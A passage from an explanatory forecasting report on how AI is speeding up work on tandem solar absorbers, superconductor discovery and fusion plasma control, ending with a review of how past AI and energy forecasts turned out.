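A commercial tandem containing an AI-found molecule is plausible by the early 2030s. A manufacturer that already makes tandems could change one thin layer without redesigning the panel, but it would have to repeat the aging tests. It might also keep the molecule secret. A forecasting question on this should require a named molecule, a dated record of how AI found it, and outdoor results for panels with and without it.

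Such a molecule would not settle the earlier question about selling 1 gigawatt of panels with an AI-proposed light absorber by the end of 2036. The Caelux agreement suggests that tandems could easily reach a gigawatt by then, but probably with perovskites that people chose. The question also has a loophole, because a company could let software change a perovskite's bromine content by 1 percent and call the result a new absorber. The question should require the new composition to beat the old one by a stated margin in efficiency or lifetime. Under that rule, growing tandem sales are only weak evidence for a Yes, and a forecaster should wait until an AI-proposed absorber has survived at least a year outdoors before raising the estimate much.

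## Superconductors

Physicists can test a new superconductor much faster than a solar panel, because they can cool a sample and measure its resistance within days. AI has helped laboratories find several superconductors, but the best superconducts only within seven degrees of absolute zero. The tools used to find them are also least reliable on copper oxides, the one family known to superconduct in liquid nitrogen.

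### What makes a superconductor useful

In an ordinary wire, electrons lose energy as heat when they scatter off flaws and vibrating atoms. Below a superconductor's critical temperature, electrons form pairs that move without scattering, and the resistance drops to zero. The material also pushes out magnetic fields, which gives physicists a second way to recognize it. They measure critical temperatures in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius but are counted from absolute zero. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K, and room temperature is about 293 K.

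A useful superconductor also has to work at ordinary pressure, and manufacturers have to be able to turn it into long wire or tape. It must carry a large current in a strong magnetic field, as in a hospital scanner or a fusion machine. Too much current or too strong a field destroys superconductivity, and both limits fall as the material warms. A common approximation for the highest field it can withstand is

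*H*(*T*) = *H*(0) × (1 − *t*²)/(1 + *t*²)

where *H*(0) is the limit near absolute zero and *t* is the operating temperature divided by the critical temperature. A material with a critical temperature of 300 K would keep only about 2 percent of its maximum field at 293 K. To keep half, it would need a critical temperature of about 508 K, or 235 degrees Celsius. In liquid nitrogen, a critical temperature of 133 K would be enough to keep half. Real materials deviate from the formula, but a material could settle the Metaculus discovery question as Yes and still make a poor magnet at room temperature.

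### The records

The founders of Periodic Labs put the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure at about 135 K, according to a profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. The record material is a copper oxide that contains mercury. Every well-established superconductor that works above 77 K at ordinary pressure is a copper oxide.

Under pressure, hydrogen-rich compounds called hydrides superconduct at the highest known temperatures. Lanthanum hydride superconducts at about 250 K, or -23 degrees Celsius, but only at around 1.7 million times atmospheric pressure. Some groups have since reported higher temperatures at even greater pressures. Physicists reach these pressures by squeezing a speck of material between two diamonds, so none of the samples could be made into a wire.

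### Why prediction is hard

Physicists have a good theory of conventional superconductors. An electron moving through the crystal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly toward it, and this disturbance attracts a second electron. The critical temperature is roughly

*T*c = (*ω*/1.2) exp[−1.04(1 + *λ*)/(*λ* − *μ*(1 + 0.62*λ*))]

Here *ω* is a typical frequency of the atoms' vibrations, expressed as a temperature, and *λ* is how strongly the vibrations affect the electrons. *μ* represents the repulsion between electrons and is usually about 0.13 in metallic compounds. Finding *ω* and *λ* requires calculating how the electrons respond to each way the crystal can vibrate, which takes far longer than a standard DFT energy calculation.

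Small errors in *λ*, the electron-phonon coupling strength, cause large errors in the predicted critical temperature because the formula is exponential. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) reports a calculated *λ* of 0.477 for YRu3B2, while measurements implied 0.44. This 8 percent difference changes the predicted critical temperature by about 60 percent.

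The formula doesn't apply to copper oxides or nickel oxides. Their electrons repel one another strongly, so the motion of each depends on where the others are, and physicists don't agree on what makes them pair up. DFT handles such materials badly. It often predicts that the compounds from which chemists make copper-oxide superconductors are metals, when they are insulators. An AI system trained on DFT results learns the same mistakes.

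Theory has therefore led to few discoveries. Albu Mustaf and colleagues list the copper oxides, the nickel oxides, the iron-based superconductors and even the conventional superconductor magnesium diboride as accidental finds. Hydrides are the main exception. Physicists calculated that they should superconduct before anyone made them, so calculation can evidently lead to a record when the theory applies.

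### A search through 2.4 million crystals

AI speeds up the search by replacing most of the slow calculations with quick estimates. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (Li, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ElementsClaw, which combines language models with a model of atoms trained on 125 million structures. The team trained the atomic model further on critical temperatures calculated with DFT.

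ElementsClaw first screened about 72,000 crystals from two databases and kept the 1,524 with a predicted critical temperature above 4 K. GPT-5 then searched the literature for evidence on each one, and people checked its findings. They confirmed that 158 were known superconductors, including 66 missing from a standard database, and that 385 were not superconductors. The other 981 remained unresolved.

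The predictions are useful for ranking, since 72 percent of the settled cases with a predicted critical temperature above 15 K were superconductors, compared with 16 percent in the lowest range. The team used all 543 settled cases to train a second model that separates superconductors from other materials. After removing toxic, radioactive and unstable compounds, ElementsClaw picked out two groups of alloys, hafnium-zirconium-rhenium and zirconium-vanadium-rhenium. It generated new structures for the first group, and the laboratory began making the best candidates.

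After these experiments, ElementsClaw ran the largest search, screening 2.4 million crystals in 28 hours of GPU time and flagging 68,000 as likely superconductors. The team chose one of these, Zr₃ScRe₈, which superconducts up to 6.5 K.

Li and colleagues made seven materials that they expected to superconduct, and six did. The paper's summary highlights four of these as new superconductors. The other two differ from one of the four only in their ratio of hafnium to zirconium. Four out of 68,000 would be a misleading success rate, because three of the four came from the earlier, smaller searches and nobody has tested most of the 68,000.

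The seventh, Zr₂VRe₃, formed as planned but pushed out only about 0.3 percent as much magnetic field as a complete superconductor would. The team attributes this to vanadium's magnetism, which can break up electron pairs and which the training data did not capture. The stability predictions were more accurate. ElementsClaw had rejected a compound with equal parts of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium as unstable, and when the team tried to make it anyway, it separated into other compounds. The system also predicted a better arrangement of atoms for Zr₄VRe₇ than the one in the GNoME list, and X-rays confirmed the prediction.

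Six out of seven is a good result, but the team was searching close to known superconductors. Five of the six have the same overall proportions as ZrRe₂, a known superconductor, with other metals replacing some of the atoms. HfZrRe₄, for example, has the composition of an equal blend of ZrRe₂ and HfRe₂. Both of those superconduct, and hafnium and zirconium atoms are nearly the same size. Cheetham and Seshadri had a similar objection to many of GNoME's crystals. The success rate would probably be lower for the candidates on the list of 68,000 that don't resemble anything known.

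### Two compounds of ruthenium

Albu Mustaf and colleagues at Rice University, Aalto University and other institutions searched one family of crystals for superconductors. These crystals contain flat layers of atoms arranged in a pattern of triangles and hexagons called a kagome lattice. This pattern can give many electrons nearly the same energy, which favors superconductivity. The team screened the family with machine learning, then ran full quantum calculations on the promising members.

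The team then made YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂ by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Measurements of magnetism, heat capacity and resistance showed superconductivity below 0.81 K in the yttrium compound and 0.95 K in the lutetium one, compared with predictions of 3.37 K and 1.88 K. The screening had initially passed over the lutetium compound because its calculated vibrations suggested the crystal might be unstable at low temperatures, but it had the higher measured critical temperature.

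A second team, Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025), made the yttrium compound independently and reported a critical temperature of 0.63 K in *YRu3B2*. A different machine-learning study had predicted 2.12 K. Both laboratories found that the compound superconducts, but both predictions were three to four times too high.

Chemists already knew of the yttrium compound and had measured its structure. A 1980 paper reported superconductivity at about 1.4 K in a version with thorium in place of half the yttrium. Nobody reported superconductivity in the pure compound for another 45 years, so AI probably brought the discovery forward. But a magnetic field of about 0.1 tesla destroys superconductivity in either ruthenium compound, and a typical hospital MRI scanner operates at 1.5 tesla.

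### How cold the new superconductors are

| | Temperature (K) |
|---|---|
| YRu₃B₂ | 0.63–0.81 |
| LuRu₃B₂ | 0.95 |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | 2.5 |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | 3.5 |
| *Liquid helium boils* | 4.2 |
| HfZrRe₄ | 5.9 |
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | 6.5 |
| *Liquid nitrogen boils* | 77 |
| Copper oxide containing mercury | About 135 |
| Lanthanum hydride, at about 1.7 million atmospheres | About 250 |
| *Room temperature* | 293 |

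Some news headlines called these materials room-temperature superconductors, but they superconduct only at more than 280 K below room temperature. Even Zr₃ScRe₈ has to be about 70 K colder than liquid nitrogen. Niobium-titanium, the alloy used in most hospital MRI scanners, superconducts at higher temperatures, up to about 9 K, and contains no rhenium, one of the rarest elements in the Earth's crust. All six materials that the two projects highlight have been made and measured, which is the second milestone, but none has a clear route to the third.

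### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs has a more ambitious goal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Liam Fedus and his co-founder Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led the work on GNoME, discuss a high-temperature superconductor as the company's "north star." Copper oxides already count as high-temperature superconductors, so a forecaster needs to specify a temperature for this goal. A new material that worked at 80 K might satisfy the company's description without improving on existing materials.

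GNoME did not use language models. According to 机器之心, Fedus and Çubuk founded Periodic partly to combine the two and add a laboratory. The company's first laboratory, in Menlo Park, California, mixes powders and heats them until they react. Contrary Research reports that Çubuk compares the robot skill needed for this to that of coffee-making robots in airports. Chemists make many superconductors and magnets this way, so the laboratory could in principle make a new copper oxide. This gives Periodic an advantage over systems that only calculate, because mixing and heating powders does not require a correct theory of copper oxides. But the company still has to choose which powders to mix, and its simulations will help least with copper oxides.

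Neon, the company's first model, works on a later step, identifying what came out of the furnace. 网易's *1300张卡叫板10万卡！前OpenAI副总裁出手，硬核难题击败GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Neon has about a trillion parameters and that its final training used at most 1,300 Nvidia H200 chips. On 134 difficult X-ray patterns, many from samples with several compounds mixed together, Neon succeeded 55.3 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. Neon also beat GPT-6 Astra, and it cost a little over $4 per problem, compared with about $7 for Astra.

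Periodic chose the problems and built the software tools that all the models used, which may favor its own model, Neon. The tools matter a lot, since Periodic's succeeded 3.8 times as often as a setup based on Claude Code with standard X-ray tools, at a similar cost per problem. Neon also led on 198 other problems from chemical systems that Periodic had kept out of the model's training data, though these were easier.

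Better X-ray analysis would help the search for superconductors because new ones can first appear in impure samples, as the first copper oxide to superconduct above 77 K did in 1987. Misreading an impurity can also create a false alarm, as with LK-99. An X-ray pattern shows which crystals are present, but not whether they superconduct. Periodic has yet to announce a superconductor that outperforms existing ones.

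Periodic Labs could do well without finding a new superconductor. Its founders told investors that the goal includes smaller ones, such as automated synthesis, that are valuable in themselves. The company already has customers in the semiconductor industry, and Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* describes its work for a chipmaker that has trouble keeping chips cool. Growing revenue would therefore be weak evidence that the company is close to finding a superconductor.

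### Whether a room-temperature superconductor can exist

The formula for conventional superconductors can also show what a critical temperature of 293 K would require, if *μ* is 0.13.

| Coupling (*λ*) | Vibration frequency needed (*ω*, in K) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4,900 |
| 2 | 2,200 |
| 3 | 1,700 |

The formula underestimates critical temperatures when the coupling is strong, so the real requirements may be up to about 20 percent lower, but they are still extreme. The fastest vibrations in diamond, one of the stiffest materials known, correspond to about 1,900 K, and diamond's *ω* is lower than that because *ω* is an average over all of a crystal's vibrations. Only materials full of very light atoms, especially hydrogen, are likely to come close to the required values.

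Fast vibrations and strong coupling also tend to work against each other. Stiff bonds make atoms vibrate faster, but the atoms also move less, so they affect the electrons less. Albu Mustaf and colleagues give stiffer vibrations as one reason that YRu₃B₂ and LuRu₃B₂ have weaker coupling than a related compound, LaRu₃Si₂, which superconducts at about 7 K. If the coupling gets too strong, the vibrations soften until the crystal changes into a different structure, which may not superconduct. Very high pressure lets hydrides have both fast vibrations and strong coupling, but most of them fall apart when the pressure is released.

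The best conventional superconductor at ordinary pressure is still magnesium diboride, which superconducts below 39 K. These arguments make a conventional superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure very unlikely, but they don't prove it impossible. For example, a compound made under high pressure might keep its structure when the pressure is released, as diamond does.

The arguments barely apply to unconventional superconductors. Before 1986 many physicists expected critical temperatures to go no higher than around 30 K, and the copper oxides then passed that limit within months. No known law of physics forbids a critical temperature of 293 K. Optimists can also point out that chemists found most families by accident and have tested only a small fraction of possible compounds. But decades of intensive work on copper oxides have not brought their critical temperatures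 close to room temperature. Without an agreed theory, nobody can say whether another family could do better, and a forecaster should be unsure whether the target material exists at all.

### Forecasting a target that may not exist

The usual question, "How long until someone finds it?", assumes that there is something to find. A better forecast splits the question in two. Let *p* be the chance that a suitable material exists, and *h* the chance of finding it in any given year if it does. The chance of a discovery within *n* years is then

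*p* × [1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ]

Suppose a forecaster gives existence a 50 percent chance. The table covers the 14 years from 2027 to 2040, with illustrative values of *h*.

| Yearly chance of finding it, if it exists | Chance of discovery by the end of 2040 | Chance it exists, if nobody has found it by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12% | 43% |
| 5% | 26% | 33% |
| 20% | 48% | 4% |

Raising the yearly chance tenfold, from 2 to 20 percent, raises the chance of discovery only fourfold. The forecast can't exceed 50 percent, however good AI becomes, unless the forecaster becomes more confident that the material exists. Progress in AI should mostly change *h*, the yearly chance. Only evidence about physics, such as an accepted theory of the copper oxides or a new family with a much higher critical temperature, should greatly change *p*, the probability that the material exists.

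The last column shows why failure becomes more informative as searches improve. A failed search with slow tools hardly changes the forecaster's estimate, but 14 years of failure with excellent tools would be strong evidence that the superconductor being sought doesn't exist.

A failed search is evidence against a material's existence only if the search could have detected it. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a room-temperature superconductor exists, and a 90 percent chance that any such material would be unconventional. Even a perfect search that ruled out every conventional material would lower the chance of existence only to 47 percent. ElementsClaw's screening of 2.4 million crystals was far from perfect, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its training data is inadequate for copper oxides and iron-based superconductors. The absence of a room-temperature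 candidate from its results is therefore almost no evidence that none exists.

Questions that ask for a discovery date need particular care because the material may not exist. Someone who gives it a 40 percent chance of existing has no median date, because they think the discovery will probably never happen. If a site accepts only dates, that person has to put most of the probability after the last one available, and readers may mistake "never" for "late." A yes-or-no question with a deadline avoids this problem.

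Forecasters can also ask about lower thresholds. Copper oxides already superconduct above 77 K at ordinary pressure, so whether an AI-proposed material will do the same depends much less on unknown physics. An earlier sign of progress would be an AI-proposed material that beats magnesium diboride's 39 K at ordinary pressure. That threshold is six times the critical temperature of Zr₃ScRe₈, and passing it would be the first good evidence that AI can find more than close relatives of weak superconductors.

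## Fusion

Laboratories have produced fusion for decades, but it is still uncertain when fusion plants will sell electricity, and at what price. AI already helps control the plasma in existing machines. It has done much less to speed up development of the giant magnets, fuel supply and radiation-resistant walls that a power plant also needs.

### Magnets and lasers

Atomic nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at high speed. In a magnetic fusion device, this takes temperatures of about 100 million degrees Celsius. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse more easily than other fuels.

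A tokamak holds the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Part of its magnetic field comes from coils and part from a current through the plasma, which can become unstable. A stellarator relies almost entirely on twisted coils, so it is easier to run continuously but harder to design and build.

In laser fusion, lasers crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which burns in less than a billionth of a second, before it can fly apart. The US National Ignition Facility (NIF) does this with 192 lasers. In April 2025 one of its shots released 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.1 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 4.

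No magnetic machine has reached a gain of 1. The European tokamak JET came closest, with about 0.67 in 1997. In 2023 it released 69 megajoules of fusion energy over about five seconds. Other tokamaks have held plasmas for much longer without producing significant fusion energy, including France's WEST, which held a plasma for 22 minutes in February 2025.

### From gain in the fuel to electricity for sale

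These gains are measured against only the energy that reaches the fuel. NIF's lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the April 2025 shot released about 3 percent as much energy as it used.

A hypothetical magnetic plant releases 500 megawatts of fusion power. Half of the electricity its heaters use reaches the plasma, its turbines turn 40 percent of the heat into electricity, and its magnets, pumps and refrigerators need 60 megawatts.

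| Fuel gain (Q) | Heaters use (MW) | Turbines generate (MW) | Left to sell (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 400 | −660 |
| 5 | 200 | 240 | −20 |
| 10 | 100 | 220 | 60 |
| 25 | 40 | 208 | 108 |

At a Q of 5, which would be enough to satisfy question A above, this plant would still have to buy electricity. At a Q of 10, it could sell 60 megawatts. Selling that much all year at $50 per megawatt-hour would bring in about $26 million, far too little to repay a plant that cost billions.

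### Controlling the plasma's shape

A tokamak's control system has to adjust the magnetic field thousands of times a second to keep the plasma off the walls. Engineers normally calculate the coil currents in advance, then add separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. A new plasma shape can require a lot of redesign.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network on TCV, a research tokamak in Switzerland. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favors actions that score well. The network was trained on up to 5,000 copies of a simulator at once, usually for one to three days, and then ran the real machine without further training.

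The network read 34 loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 magnetic field probes and the currents in 19 coils, and it set the coils' voltages 10,000 times a second. In the basic test, the plasma's edge was off target by an average of 0.75 centimeters, well within the team's 2-centimeter goal, and its current was off by about 0.5 percent. The same method produced several unusual shapes, including two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for a fifth of a second.

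The main benefit was less design work. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably have held the two plasmas too, but only after extensive engineering. A conventional controller also started each experiment before handing over to the network.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up by Google DeepMind and the TCV team, acknowledges that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with conventional control. The new version improved shape accuracy by up to 65 percent in simulation and learned new tasks at least three times as fast.

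### Avoiding instabilities

Even a well-shaped plasma can develop a tearing instability. The magnetic field forms surfaces nested like the layers of an onion, and the instability breaks some of them, so heat leaks out. This can lead to a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. According to *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), even a few disruptions could permanently damage parts of ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France.

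Researchers tested an AI controller on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller received the plasma's electron density, electron temperature, rotation, pressure and magnetic field twist at different depths. It adjusted the total power of the heating beams and how triangular the plasma's cross-section was.

The controller trained on a model that predicted the plasma's pressure and its risk of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. Its score was

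*R* = *β* if *T* < *k*, and *k* − *T* otherwise

where *β* is the pressure relative to what the magnetic field can support, *T* is the predicted risk from 0 to 1, and *k* is the limit set by the researchers. With a limit of 0.5 and a pressure of 2, a risk of 0.4 earns 2 points, but a risk of 0.6 costs 0.1. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until just before the risk reaches the limit.

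| Control | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Pressure of 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional | Pressure of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 seconds, disruption at 3.1 |
| AI | Risk limit of 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 seconds |
| AI | Risk limit of 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| AI | Risk limit of 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, at higher risk |

The most cautious AI setting failed because the controller had already cut the beams to minimum power when the danger appeared. With a limit of 0.5, the AI achieved higher pressure over the whole run than the stable conventional run. But these are single runs with different settings, so they can't show how much AI lowers the disruption rate. Seo and colleagues call the work a proof of concept.

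Both experiments reached the third milestone for fusion, a test on an existing device. Neither machine was trying to produce net energy.

Later research has extended learned control to more tasks. Wang, Pau and colleagues used a learned model to plan safe shutdowns (*Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, 2025). *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that works directly from raw magnetic signals.

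*Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (Choi, Nam and Seo, November 2026) describes a controller for a simulated machine the size of ITER. It regulates the plasma's stored energy and magnetic twist together by adjusting the current, beam power and height of the plasma. Training used 4,000 simulated runs of up to 200 seconds each, or at most about nine days of plasma, which would be impractical on a real machine. The controller still worked when the team biased a measurement or changed the physics model, but it has not yet controlled a real plasma.

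### Replacing slow simulations

Detailed plasma simulations are too slow to use between experiments, so researchers train neural networks to reproduce their results. The networks also reproduce any errors in the simulations, as machine-learned potentials do with DFT. Choi and colleagues used one such network, QLKNN, to estimate how turbulence carries heat out of the plasma.

Google DeepMind has worked with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) since 2025. CFS is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, and the two companies use TORAX, DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, to plan its experiments. In October 2026 CFS took on a larger project with DeepMind, the chipmaker NVIDIA, four national laboratories and others. The Russian news report *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) describes their plan for a digital twin, a simulation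 that updates itself with data from the real machine.

The goal is for the twin to predict a complete SPARC pulse in less than 20 minutes, so that physicists can use each result to plan the next pulse. This would help only if the predictions were also accurate. The team will first test the method on an existing machine.

Other projects are building similar tools. STELLAR-AI, a computing platform at Princeton's plasma physics laboratory, connects AI and simulations to the laboratory's fusion experiments. The Australian National University has Google.org funding to modernize a simulation code with AI (ANU, 2026). Both projects could save researchers time, but neither is itself a fusion result.

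### Designing stellarators and laser targets

Stellarator designers look for a magnetic field that confines the plasma well and for buildable coils that can produce it. A small change in a coil can spoil the confinement. Fast learned models let designers compare many more shapes before building anything. *Counterexamples to Grad's conjecture* (2026) cites neural networks whose solutions balance the forces in a stellarator plasma more exactly than those of conventional software.

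AI has also contributed to the mathematics of fusion. In 1967 Harold Grad conjectured that a smooth plasma with nested pressure surfaces could not exist without a special symmetry, such as that of a perfect doughnut. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped overturn the conjecture in hours.

*Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gives explicit formulas for plasmas that violate the conjecture. *Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry* (Issan, Citrin and colleagues, 2026) extends them to less symmetric shapes. Programmers can use these exact solutions to find errors in design software. But stellarators had been running for decades before the conjecture was disproved, so disproving it doesn't bring a power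 plant much closer.

In laser fusion, designers choose the fuel capsule's size, layers and materials, and the timing of the laser pulse. Los Alamos National Laboratory built URSA, a group of AI agents that plan research, write and run simulations, search the literature and propose new hypotheses. The US Department of Energy reports that researchers have used URSA to design fusion capsules, but gives no results. Each design remains a candidate until researchers test it in a laser experiment and compare it with a human design.

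A laser fusion power plant would also need about ten fuel capsules a second, or 864,000 a day, and making that many cheaply is a separate problem from designing a better capsule.

### What sets the pace

When deuterium and tritium fuse, a fast neutron carries away 80 percent of the energy. These neutrons knock atoms in the walls out of place and create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. In a plant with a neutron load of 2 megawatts per square meter, the neutrons would displace each atom in the steel nearest the plasma about 20 times a year.

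AI can help choose which alloys to test. DOE describes MALA, a machine-learning program that calculates the electronic structure of 2,000 atoms more than 5,000 times faster than DFT and can handle more than 100,000 atoms. Larger simulations could help researchers better understand radiation damage. But showing that a steel survives three years in a plant requires exposing it to the neutron dose it would receive in that time. No existing source produces enough fusion-like neutrons for this, and the one under construction in Spain, IFMIF-DONES, won't be ready before the 2030s.

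The supply of tritium fuel is another constraint. A plant that releases 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation. The world's civilian supply is only a few tens of kilograms, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Plants will have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs a neutron.

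Each fusion reaction uses one tritium atom and releases one neutron. Some neutrons escape or hit something else instead of breeding new tritium, so the plant needs a material such as beryllium or lead that releases extra neutrons when struck. AI can optimize the layout of the breeding system, but no one has yet run a full system in a fusion machine.

Magnets and buildings take years as well. CFS wound its magnets from superconducting tape that had to carry large currents and withstand strong forces. Its first large prototype worked in 2021, and another magnet, designed for rapid changes in current, passed its tests in 2024. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets, according to an article on its blog, *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

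A plant also needs permits and a grid connection. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to regulate fusion more like particle accelerators than like conventional nuclear reactors, which should make licensing easier. AI can draft applications and check safety calculations, but regulators still have to review them and hear objections.

### One schedule: SPARC and ARC

CFS has raised $4 billion since its founding in 2018. The company's chief executive said SPARC was "about 80% complete" in August 2026 (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). That month Shankland wrote that SPARC would start operating "in coming months," and in late November CFS was still building it.

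World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives SPARC's predicted output as 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, with a Q above 10. The company's first power plant, ARC, should follow in Virginia. CFS plans for ARC to supply about 400 megawatts of electricity, starting in the early 2030s. It published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics in June, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026), and has applied for a grid connection, as Tyler August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?*

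The company hasn't said how much time it expects AI to save. The durations below are invented to show where AI could matter. In this example, work starts in January 2027 and AI halves the length of every stage it can affect.

| Stage | Without AI (years) | With AI (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Finish SPARC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Tune SPARC and study its plasma | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Complete ARC's design | 1 | 0.5 |
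| License and build ARC | 4 | 4 |
| Start up and tune ARC | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **8.25** | **6.5** |

If AI made three of the stages twice as fast, it would bring ARC's first power forward from early 2035 to the middle of 2033. If AI made them ten times faster, the total time to first power would still be 5.1 years, because finishing SPARC and building ARC would take 4.75 years.

These totals assume that the stages don't overlap, but CFS is already designing ARC while it assembles SPARC. If the design is finished before SPARC produces results, designing it faster doesn't help, and the time AI saves falls from 1.75 years to 1.25.

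SPARC could also settle question A (a Q of at least 5 by the end of 2040) about a decade early. The Metaculus median of July 2037 looks late unless SPARC falls well short of its design or is badly delayed. But SPARC would probably fail question A's AI test, which requires a saving of at least two years, because in this example AI brings its result forward by only nine months.

### Current targets

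The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines a project's finish date. ITER's dates below come from its 2024 schedule, and Britain set the 2040 goal for its STEP plant before the recent advances in AI.

| Project | Target | Date | Is AI on the critical path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFS, SPARC | Start operating | "Coming months," as of August 2026 | No; assembly sets the date |
| CFS, SPARC | Q above 1 | After a gradual increase in power; no date stated | Partly, in tuning the plasma |
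| Helion | Supply electricity to Microsoft | 2028 | No public evidence that it is |
| CFS, ARC | Supply about 400 MW to the grid | Early 2030s | Partly, in design and start-up; construction matters more |
| ITER | Begin research, then use deuterium and tritium | 2034, then 2039 | No for assembly; possibly later, to avoid disruptions |
| US pilot plant | Deliver the first one | 2035 | Yes, according to the plan |
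| Britain's STEP | Complete a prototype plant | 2040 | Probably not; construction and fuel matter more |

Helion's target date, given in TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise*, is the most demanding. The article also reports that Pacific Fusion, another American company, has broken ground on a test facility in New Mexico. Both companies still have to show that their approaches produce net energy.

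The goal of a US fusion pilot plant by 2035 comes from *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs*, a set of slides by the SCAC Genesis Mission Subcommittee, which advises the Department of Energy. The plan is to combine data from more than 100 fusion facilities, train a general fusion model, and build a "universal digital twin" to help design reactors.

The subcommittee expects AI to bring fusion forward by five years. It also promises to accelerate fusion development "10 to 100x," which can't apply to the whole schedule. If fusion takes nine years with AI, from 2026 to 2035, and would take 14 without it, the speedup is about 1.6 times. The larger figure could be right for individual simulations, some of which should shrink from hours to milliseconds, according to the slides.

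### Optimists and skeptics

Optimists have better evidence than they did a few years ago. CFS has built and tested the magnets that reviewers once considered SPARC's greatest risk. Its physicists also have more than one way to reach a Q above 1. They can run the magnets at full strength with an ordinary plasma, or use a weaker field with a plasma in high-confinement mode, which loses heat more slowly. SPARC is designed to reach a Q above 10, so it could fall far short of that and still exceed 1.

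The case for a large contribution from AI depends as much on avoiding mistakes as on working faster. If a digital twin revealed a flaw in ARC before construction, it might save several years of rebuilding. A controller that prevented one serious disruption could save months of repairs. If simulations became good enough to replace an entire test machine, AI could save the five years that the subcommittee hopes for. No project has yet shown savings of this kind, but a forecast based only on faster tuning would leave them out.

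Skeptics point out that a record usually measures one part of a much larger problem. MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) discusses General Fusion, a Canadian company that announced in October that it had heated a plasma to about 12 million degrees. This was an advance for its type of machine, but a tokamak power plant needs a plasma roughly ten times as hot. Even a plasma that performs perfectly doesn't show that the walls will last or that the plant can make enough tritium.

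Some of the plasma physics also remains uncertain. Researchers discovered high-confinement mode on a German tokamak in 1982. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion's 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026) describes a new Swiss explanation of the mode, with estimates of how much heating SPARC and ITER will need to reach it. A model trained on data from older machines could be wrong about a new machine that operates under different conditions.

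A magnetic machine will probably pass a Q of 1 within a few years, but commercial power will probably take much longer. Forecasters could use SPARC to measure AI's contribution. Before the first pulse, CFS could estimate how many pulses SPARC would need to reach a Q above 1 without its digital twin, and publish that estimate along with the twin's predictions for each pulse. If SPARC then needed far fewer pulses and the predictions were accurate, that would be good evidence that AI had saved experimental time.

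## How past forecasts have fared

The target dates of many older forecasts about AI and energy have passed. Most people expected AI to improve more slowly than it has in recent years, and expected new energy machines and materials too soon. Products already in mass production are a partial exception. Solar panels in particular became cheap much faster than experts expected.

### One tournament, two opposite errors

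The clearest comparison comes from a contest held from June to October 2022, in which one group of 169 superforecasters and specialists predicted risks and technologies. It is described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the main results. In the AI rows below, the percentages are the chances forecasters gave to what happened.

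| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome | Forecasts were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% | Happened | Too slow |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | Happened | Too slow |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% | Happened | Too slow |
| Gold-level AI at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
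| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 | Too optimistic |
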